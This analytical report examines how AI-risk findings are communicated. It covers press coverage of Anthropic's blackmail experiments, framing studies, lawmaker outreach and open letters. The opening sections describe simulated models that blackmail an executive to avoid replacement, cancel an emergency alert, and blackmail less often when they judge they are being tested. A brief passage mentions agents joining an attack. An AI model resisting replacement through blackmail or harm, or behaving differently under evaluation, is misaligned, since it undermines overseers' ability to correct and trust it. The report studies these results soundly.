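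Anthropic had more serious concerns than the blackmail. Many of its "most concerning findings" were about early versions of Opus 4 that obeyed harmful instructions and would readily help plan a terrorist attack. The company believed it had largely fixed this problem before launch. But a story about an AI blackmailing an engineer over an affair has the conflict and surprise that editors look for.

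### The first headlines

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (23 May 2025) made clear that the emails were fictional and that Anthropic had placed Opus 4 at the third of its four risk levels largely because of concerns about nuclear and biological weapons. Some other coverage wrongly presented the blackmail as the reason for that rating.

Fortune (2025) opened by reporting that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced", then described the fictional company and the instruction to think about long-term consequences. PC Gamer's headline included the 84% figure and an outside evaluator's finding that the model deceived people more than any other leading model. Further down, the article said the 84% figure "requires context". The evaluator, Apollo Research, had tested only an early version of the model and had advised Anthropic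 not to deploy it. That version had serious problems with harmful instructions. Anthropic believed the finished model behaved roughly like others on the market but had not repeated Apollo's tests on it.

### The fuller study

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* followed on 20 June and extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that oversaw the email of a fictional company. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that the company was moving towards a more global outlook and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared this outlook. They also revealed that Johnson was having an affair.

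The researchers wrote the emails to rule out harmless options. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board could not be reached, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. A second version kept the threat of replacement but gave the model no goal that conflicted with the company's. The researchers ran each model 100 times on each version.

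| Model | Blackmail with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail with replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

The second column matters because many people took the study to show that AI models want to survive. For some models, including GPT-4.1, the threat of replacement alone produced no blackmail. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, along with two other rules, cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

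Anthropic put its main caveats in the list of highlights near the top, where it described the companies as hypothetical and said the researchers had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. It was less cautious in the first chart, which showed five popular models with blackmail rates between 79% and 96%. The full chart further down included four models at 15% or lower.

In an even more extreme test, the executive was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived" and left out models that seemed to have misunderstood it. Seven of the ten remaining models cancelled the alert in more than half of runs.

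### Which caveats survived

Reporters covered the June study within hours. Zeff (2025) reported in TechCrunch's *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* that the setting was simulated and that Anthropic considered blackmail unlikely and uncommon, but the headline mentioned neither. Nolan's (2025) headline, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, was more careful, as it included "up to" and the condition that something threatened the models' goals or existence. VentureBeat mentioned the simulation but wrote that the systems "deliberately chose harmful actions", which describes them in human terms and may affect how readers judge the risk. FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* led with the server room test, which Anthropic had described as the least realistic.

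In a commentary for the legal website Lawfare, Peter Salib described the study's findings to lawyers and policymakers in stronger terms than Anthropic had. He wrote that essentially every model tested was willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage "and even murder" to avoid replacement or shutdown, though the summary above the article mentioned simulations. Anthropic reported the lethal test for only ten models, and one of them never cancelled the alert. In the main espionage test, Anthropic had also assured the models that nobody would shut them down, so survival could not have been their reason for leaking documents.

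| Text | Headline or leading claim | Caveats elsewhere in the text include |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Opus 4 blackmailed in 84% of runs | Fictional company; no harmless way to avoid replacement; rare in the finished model |
| Axios | New model can deceive and blackmail | Fictional emails |
| Fortune, May | Model often blackmails when facing replacement | Fictional company; instruction to consider long-term consequences |
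| PC Gamer | Claude blackmails in 84% of runs | The figure needs context |
| *Agentic misalignment* | Models from all developers sometimes acted harmfully | Simulated; harmless options closed off; no known real cases |
| Zeff | Most models will resort to blackmail | Simulated; unlikely and uncommon |
| FOX 29 | AI is willing to let humans die | The extreme scenarios were fictional |
| Salib | Nearly every model was willing to blackmail, spy and kill | Simulated |

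Of the experiment's caveats, news coverage most often kept the fictional setting, though none of the headlines from Axios, PC Gamer, TechCrunch, Fortune's June article or FOX 29 mentioned it. The absence of harmless options is harder to explain in a sentence but matters more for judging the risk. A reader who knows only that the company was invented might still assume that the model could have sent a polite email and chose blackmail instead.

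Officials also heard about the finding in meetings. At least one think tank that briefs European policymakers on AI risk has used the June study in most of its presentations. This does not show that any official acted on the result.

### Was the scenario too contrived?

Critics called the scenario contrived, and much of their evidence comes from Anthropic's own account. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave, so the 96% rate is close to the worst case they could find rather than a typical result.

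The models may also have recognised the test. In one experiment, the researchers told Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use and asked it to decide which before acting. Over 500 runs, it stated that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and blackmailed in 6.5% of those runs. It concluded that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It reached no conclusion in the remaining runs. Even if it had blackmailed in all of these, its overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with 86% or more in the versions without the notice, so one added paragraph can greatly change the headline number.

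Anthropic instead concluded from the same experiment that artificial tests may understate the danger in real use if models behave better when they think they are being tested. It admitted that it could not be sure, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. It also defended the forced choice as a way of measuring one kind of misbehaviour cleanly across many models. The aim was to find problems before they caused harm, and Anthropic considered these exact scenarios unlikely but possible.

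The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that several other companies' models also blackmailed at high rates, although the researchers had not adjusted the prompts for them. The result can't be only a quirk of two Claude models. The critics are right, however, that a rate from such a test is not the chance of blackmail in ordinary use, which also depends on how often a similar situation arises:

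P(blackmail in a task) = P(such a situation arises) × P(blackmail | such a situation)

If such a situation arose in one of every ten million tasks, a model with a 96% blackmail rate would attempt blackmail about once in ten million tasks. Even at that low rate, a model handling a billion tasks a day would make about 96 attempts daily. The test only estimates how often a model attempts blackmail once it is in such a situation, and nobody knows how often the situation arises.

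### From headline to training

Anthropic published the code for its experiments so that other developers could test their own models. Anthropic's response is better documented than theirs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), published in May 2026, a year after the system card, describes how the company tried to train this kind of behaviour out of older Claude models. When it trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

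The path from finding to action was much shorter than usual because Anthropic, which found the problem, could also fix it. The company had studied the behaviour before any reporter wrote about it, so the work is not evidence that Anthropic acted because of the headlines.

If AI news resembles medical news, far fewer people are likely to hear about the training than about the blackmail. Newspapers covered 13.1% of the first studies to report a link, such as one between a gene and a disease, but only 2.4% of later studies of such links, according to *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*. Officials who still rely on the 2025 figures may therefore worry about models that developers have since replaced or retrained.

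A lower blackmail rate would not necessarily mean that a model was safer. Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on cases like those in the test. The models then scored better on that test but no better on separate audits of their behaviour. A developer could use such training to lower the blackmail rate that made headlines without making its model any safer elsewhere.

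## Experiments on how AI risk is worded

Reporters covering the blackmail experiment had to choose which result to lead with and which words to use to describe what the model did. Researchers have run experiments on both kinds of choice and often call both "framing", though they are different.

Some experiments vary the harm. One group reads that AI could wipe out humanity, another that it could take people's jobs, and the researchers compare the reactions. Other experiments keep the harm the same and vary only whether a model is described as something that "makes decisions" or something that has "mechanisms".

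Researchers can choose how to describe a finding but cannot change its subject. METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR could truthfully describe this as a break-in at a company or as an early case of people losing control of AI, but not as a finding about jobs or children, however well those subjects do in tests. Experiments that compare harms are therefore more useful to campaigners, who can choose which research to promote, than to researchers.

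### Extinction headlines and present-day harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI catastrophe. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in writing style.

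The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An average rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step and the rest not moving. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but chance could explain that rise once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none of the effects were real, about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

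Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too, by 0.18 points out of five. The best evidence that extinction risk distracts from present harms came from the second experiment, with 3,000 people, in which extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce the drop. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11, with a 95% range from about −0.2 to 0.4.

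These results are about what individual readers believe a few minutes after seeing headlines. The critics also worry about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. A story about extinction could take the place of an article about bias even if it didn't reduce any reader's concern about bias.

Both sides of this argument can quote the study, because the paper's title and the press release accurately emphasize different results. The title gives the experimental result, that extinction stories do not distract, which is more useful to people who warn about extinction. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, led with a simpler comparison, that people worry more about present harms than about future catastrophe, which is more useful to their critics.

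### Which harms people would act on

Someone can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages drawn at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

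In its simplest form, the score for a message in this kind of test is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Of the six themes, jobs had the highest average score, children also did well, and extinction came last. The theme mattered more than the persuasive tactic, since messages about jobs and children did better than the rest with every tactic. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among those aged 18 to 24.

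A ranking shows only which messages people prefer. Some theme would have come last even if all 18 messages were highly persuasive, or if none were. There was no control group, because every participant saw messages from the same pool, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone later signed or wrote anything.

An average score can also hide a message's strong appeal to a minority. Suppose messages A and B are each shown 100 times. People pick A as the most compelling 10 times and as the least compelling 60 times, and never pick B as either. A scores −0.5 and B scores 0, although only A was anyone's first choice. A campaign that needs a few committed volunteers might do better with A.

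People may also be poor judges of what would move them to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) likewise found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but note that AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies.

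Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The Lab scored each harm on an index of participants' willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38. Extinction scored lowest, at 14. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

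The 14 is an index score, not the percentage of readers who were willing to act. An index can also make a small gap look large. In a hypothetical example, 30% of people sign a petition after reading about the environment and 24% sign after reading about extinction. If the index sets 23% as 0 and 30% as 100, extinction scores 14, although four fifths as many people signed.

The number of readers per harm also limits how much the ranking can show. The Lab's funding proposal on the site Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight groups. If the final trial also had eight, about 430 people read each text, and the margin of error on the difference between two petition rates would be roughly six percentage points. Neighbouring harms on the index could easily swap places if the trial were repeated.

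The people behind both studies have a stake in the subject. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups of the public who would act on messages about AI risk. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last. But they also argue in the paper for campaigning on everyday harms, and they wrote the messages they tested.

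Social Change Lab set out to help AI safety campaigners, and its founder worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. A sceptic could suspect that this background influenced the high score for environmental harms. The Lab registered its plans in advance and assigned readers at random, which makes it harder to skew the results, but these steps don't rule out bias in how vividly each harm was described.

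The two studies had similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which came first in the American survey and scored only 58 in the British trial. The American survey did not include environmental harms. It also asked people what would make them act, which may favour issues that worry them personally even if they see no political remedy.

### Why extinction might persuade so few people to act

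Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid AI progress unrealistic, and they engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects. The team acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI.

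Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since it is also deadly and, for most people, remote from daily life. Trippenbach and colleagues credit the 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear attack on the United States, with influencing opinion and policy. But they argue that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War.

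If that reply is right, fear of death is not the main obstacle, because a film about mass death succeeded. People may instead need a real event to help them imagine the danger. That would be better for researchers, who can often connect their findings to real events but cannot make them less frightening without misreporting them.

### A real incident in place of a warning

The market research firm Engagious tested such a connection in the summer of 2026, partly by accident. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

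In the first round, in late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. More details of the attack on Hugging Face then came out, and for the second round, in August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack. Participants who would probably have dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering now found them plausible, according to Engagious. Most had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

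The harm was the same in both rounds, but the second script gave a different reason for taking it seriously, so this is closer to a test of framing than the comparisons between extinction and jobs. The evidence is still weak, because focus groups are small, participants were not randomly assigned to scripts, and the firm made other changes between rounds. For example, it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Either change could have made the whole script more believable.

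In the first round of focus groups, participants backed six specific safety measures, including government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Conservatives accepted these measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. A group that wants a particular rule may gain more support by describing the rule clearly than by choosing which danger to emphasize.

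### Human-like wording

Many researchers criticise language that suggests AI has thoughts and intentions, such as VentureBeat's statement that models "deliberately chose harmful actions". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes what people believe. They edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. One version about language models stated that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the other had "the mechanisms behind them".

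The team paid American participants to read seven or eight pages and answer questions about AI before and after reading. It excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 718 people in the four groups used to compare wording. Another 97 people read alarming articles about AI risk, bringing the total to 815. The questions about AI covered 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, and whether testing can make AI safe.

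Hou and colleagues compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A factor of 3 in favour of "no effect" means the data are three times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small.

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence that the wording affected the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, but chance could produce roughly one weak result among 13.

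The alarming articles changed some opinions. One passage compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate measures. Afterwards, readers saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. However, there was no clear change in whether readers thought humans could lose control of AI, and the evidence favoured little or no change in whether they would hold users or developers responsible.

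The result on safety testing is less certain than the one on society. Hou and colleagues compared these 97 readers with their own earlier answers, not with a control group, and asked them different questions about testing before and after. The different questions could account for part of the apparent change. The question about society was the same both times, although people may still have guessed what answer the researchers expected.

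The alarming articles also differed from the others in subject and tone. A calm article about the same dangers might have worked just as well, so the experiment does not show that alarming language persuades people. It does suggest that researchers need not worry much about an occasional verb that makes AI sound human in a news story, at least when a reader sees it only once. Hou and colleagues did not test the effect of reading such verbs every day for years, and accuracy is still one good reason to avoid them.

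### Emails to lawmakers

Researchers can run larger experiments on lawmakers by email, because software records who opens a message or clicks a link. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran one in late 2021, working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices.

Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received basic background about the think tank and a link to its website. Each email also stressed either economic and international competition or social and ethical effects, making six versions. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar.

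Compared with the control, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices would have engaged anyway. If 5% of the control group engaged, then out of every 1,000 offices, 50 would respond to the background email, 64 to expert information and 67 to a story. If only 1% of the control group engaged, a story would add about three offices per 1,000.

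Under the 5% assumption, with about 2,400 offices in each group, stories would lead expert information by seven offices. Chance could easily explain that gap, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories did as well as expert information. The ethical emphasis also did as well as the economic one in both parties.

Part of the gap between these emails and the control may come from their different links, since a story or fact sheet on AI is probably more inviting than an organisation's website. The results may also be out of date, because offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI engaged more, and in 2021 AI was a new subject for most of them.

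Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, tested whether figures would interest state legislators in child maltreatment and its effects on mental health. They delivered 12,662 emails to 6,509 legislators in two mailings two weeks apart.

| Content of the email | Share who viewed the first email |
|---|---|
| National data | 18.5% |
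| Data for the legislator's own state | 14.8% |
| State data and the cost to the state | 22.8% |

Adding costs to the state data raised the view rate by 8 percentage points. Purtle and colleagues call this a 42.6% increase, which matches the gap divided by the midpoint of the two rates. The more usual method, dividing by the lower rate, gives 54%. State data without costs did worse than national data, which is odd if local relevance attracts attention.

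The reason may be that chance had more room than the number of emails suggests. To stop colleagues in the same legislature from comparing different emails, the researchers randomised 50 states instead of thousands of individuals. Legislators in one state share a calendar, a party balance and an email system, so their behaviour is partly alike. A standard formula shows how much this reduces the information in a sample:

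effective sample = number of people / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the average number of people in a group, and r measures how alike people in the same group are, from 0 to 1. With 6,509 legislators in 50 states, m is about 130. Even if r is 0.02, the effective sample is about 1,800. When Purtle and colleagues used a model that accounted for the states, the differences in views were no longer statistically significant.

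The email with costs attracted more views among Democrats but not among Republicans. In an earlier survey, legislators, especially Republicans, had rated economic evidence and local data as extremely important. Like the Americans who ranked messages about AI, the legislators may not have known what would get their attention. Including costs had no effect on clicks to the policy brief or requests to consult a researcher.

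*Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes trials at Penn State of emails about substance use, in which stories seemed to help. The researchers measured opens, clicks and replies. According to Penn State, the five trials each included between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. Some emails contained only information, some added a personal story from the sender, and some told another person's story.

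However, a legislator might open an email because it contains a moving story and then disagree with the policy the story is meant to support. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for policies on early childcare. The experiments with emails on AI and child maltreatment could not have detected this effect, because the researchers did not ask legislators what they thought of a policy.

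### Briefings on extinction risk

ControlAI, a British campaign group, asked lawmakers directly for their support on extinction risk, the subject that did worst in the surveys. García Martínez describes the group's meetings with more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties, held between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, a similar share were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About one in three publicly backed the group's campaign, which acknowledges concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI at the outset that lawmakers would never support such strong wording.

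García Martínez opened the briefings by showing lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories, including the heads of the leading AI companies. She found that opening with only the claim that AI could cause human extinction prompted lawmakers to ask why they should believe a campaigner. She also brought opinion polls and recent news articles as evidence that voters cared, and lawmakers often asked to keep the articles.

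Warnings from AI executives, including Altman and Amodei, who also signed the 2023 statement, did not persuade conservatives in the American focus groups. Some British parliamentarians were also suspicious and suggested that the companies were exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. But García Martínez was in the room and, unlike a recorded script, could reply that independent scientists had signed too and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

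ControlAI had no comparison group. Few parliamentarians would endorse a statement on extinction unless asked, so its outreach probably did cause most of the endorsements, but without a comparison it is harder to tell why the outreach worked. García Martínez contacted parliamentarians repeatedly, often without an introduction, and those who agreed to a 45-minute meeting may have been unusually open to the subject. Nobody knows how many would have signed after a short letter, or after a briefing on a different danger.

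Such a comparison is possible with lawmakers. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a legislature in the American South. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and drew four at random for each legislator. He could then compare the bills a legislator had heard about with the other 12, and compare legislators who had heard about a bill with those who had not. A legislator who was friendly to Zelizer or keen on new laws would be that way for all 16 bills, so these traits could not explain a difference between the four bills in the briefing and the rest. The Niskanen Center presents the results as an optimistic account of lawmakers.

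ControlAI could adapt the method by finding 140 parliamentarians willing to meet, briefing a randomly chosen 70, and sending the others only the statement at first. If 23 of the first group and 8 of the second then endorsed it, the meetings would account for about 15 endorsements. To test framing, ControlAI could instead brief both groups and stress a different danger to each.

### Extinction or everyday harms

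The results on extinction conflict less than they first appear to, because the researchers measured different things in different audiences.

| Study | Audience | What it measured | Result for extinction or severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 American and British adults | Belief | Headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 American adults | Opinions before and after reading | Alarming articles made views of AI's effect on society less positive |
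| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 American adults | Which messages people said would make them act | Last of six themes |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Index of willingness to act | Lowest score |
| García Martínez | More than 70 British parliamentarians | Public endorsement after a meeting | About one in three |

One person's behaviour could match every row. After reading about extinction, a woman might think it more likely than before and still be more inclined to write to her representative about her child's chatbot. If she were a member of parliament and a campaigner had just spent 45 minutes answering her questions, she might also sign a statement about extinction, because signing takes a minute and the famous scientists' names on it protect her from ridicule.

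Effects on belief are also a poor guide to effects on action. In two recent experiments with 14,779 people, AI chatbots changed participants' attitudes and persuaded them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. There was no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour.

The email experiments add little to the argument about extinction, because neither Schiff and Schiff nor the other email researchers tested it. They measured whether an office noticed a message, which is the earliest step towards action. The survey experiments skipped that step by putting the text in front of people, and some gave people more help understanding it than a newspaper reader would get. The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) explains that the public did not have a good grasp of what AI is, so the researchers surveyed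 250 people before their experiments to find a definition that worked.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should start with jobs, children and relationships, even if their ultimate aim is to prevent a catastrophe. Politicians respond to subjects that voters rank highly, and AI ranks low. Internet searches for AI extinction were also low after the open letters of 2023. They think anger over a chatbot's part in a suicide could lead to compulsory testing before launch, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more severe risks.

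They also acknowledge that this might not happen. A government could respond to a suicide by banning chatbots for children and then consider the matter closed, although the ban would do nothing about a model that evades its developer's monitoring. The companies could also portray the concern as a moral panic and organise against further rules.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories about inevitable harm, whether near or distant, and to explain how people can design AI to serve the public. Its aims include reducing bias and empowering marginalised communities, so its advice may not suit someone trying to warn of a sudden danger.

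The choice depends partly on the law a group wants. Voters who want safer chatbots for their children can support compulsory testing without any view on extinction, much as participants in the Engagious focus groups supported incident reports. They have less obvious reason to support a limit on how fast AI capabilities may grow, which could delay products they like. A legislator defending that limit would first have to believe in the severe risks it is meant to prevent, and then explain them.

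## Open letters

Readers of an open letter learn only who agrees with a claim, because the letter reports no new findings. Its influence depends mostly on who signed it, but also on how short it is and when it comes out. The 2023 statement on extinction risk, for example, contained no experiments or data, but García Martínez could point to its signatories when lawmakers doubted her.

### What a signature tells the reader

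The Center for AI Safety said on the page for its *Statement on AI Risk* that it organised the extinction statement because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously, meaning that everyone would know this and know that everyone else knew it. For example, two officials in the same building may both worry about AI but keep quiet for fear of ridicule, and a public list of respected names gives each of them a reason to speak.

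Collecting signatures privately before publishing an open letter can bring in experts who would not speak out alone. Suppose 100 experts are worried. Five will speak out regardless, 20 will if at least 10 others do, 40 will if at least 25 others do, and 35 never will. Without coordination, only the first five speak. An organiser who privately promises the first two groups that their names will appear together can publish 25 names at once, and the next 40 then join. The number of public critics rises from 5 to 65 although nobody has changed their mind. The Future of Life Institute privately collected signatures from hundreds of researchers before it published its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

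How much a signature reveals depends on whether the person would have signed anyway:

strength of a signature = P(signs | danger is serious) / P(signs | danger is not serious)

A campaigner who would sign whether or not the danger was serious adds almost no information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's chief scientist would have a 20% chance of signing if the danger were serious and a 2% chance if it were not. The ratio between those probabilities is 10. If the scientist also hoped that talk of powerful AI would attract investors, as some British parliamentarians suspected of AI executives, the second probability might be 10%, and the ratio would fall to 2. One unexpected signature can therefore be stronger evidence of danger than a thousand expected ones.

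Signing can also require little of the signatory. Elon Musk signed the call for a pause in the same month that he incorporated xAI to build competing models.

The signatures also have to be genuine. Pranksters added false ones to the pause letter, including one for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly denied signing it. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety confirmed the signatories of its own statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

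Readers also notice who has not signed. CIO Dive pointed out in 2023 that nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face had signed the extinction statement. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did not sign a letter defending models with published weights, and three days later it released its own position, as Willison (2026) noted.

### Four letters

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, though most press coverage began a week later. The extinction statement followed on 30 May. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the most recent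 of the four, accuses a single company.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement | MisAnthropic Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 | 18 November 2026 |
| Nearby event | GPT-4, eight days earlier | Sam Altman's US Senate testimony, two weeks earlier | No single event | Anthropic's first day of share trading, one day later |
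| Length | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words | 69 words |
| Demand | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Reject Anthropic's attempt to amass power |
| Signatories | Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and tens of thousands of others | Company heads; the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry; over 800 at launch | Steven Pinker, Judea Pearl; over 1,000 after six days |
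| Attention | Weeks of public debate | Worldwide coverage, few online searches | Worldwide coverage | Coverage alongside the share sale |
| Official mention | Members of the European Parliament | British prime minister; president of the European Commission | Former officials signed; no decision known to cite it | None known |
| Action | No major developer paused | A British summit followed, but the cause is unclear | No government has imposed the prohibition | None known to result from it |

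Counts of the pause letter's signatures differ. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported more than 50,000 in under two months, while the institute's own published list later had a little over 30,000.

Six months after the letter, developers were "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. In April 2023, though, Altman told an audience that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have had no training run to stop. He did not credit the letter for this, and criticised it for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed.

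### What the signatories of the pause letter meant

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement from technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

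The signatories wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, did not expect a thousand signatures to achieve anything by themselves, but he hoped they would bring in regulators, who could make a difference. Many signatories were more worried about misinformation, job losses or the concentration of power than about extinction.

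Some newspapers presented the letter as a mass warning of doom. The institute had put that reading in the text, but not every signatory shared it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, explained that people weigh up such a document and sign if they agree with it on average.

The more claims an open letter makes, the fewer people are likely to agree with all of them. Suppose a letter makes ten claims, and each potential signatory has an independent 90% chance of agreeing with each one. Only about 35% (0.9^10) will agree with all ten. If the others sign anyway, an official cannot tell which claims they support. A letter with one claim avoids this ambiguity.

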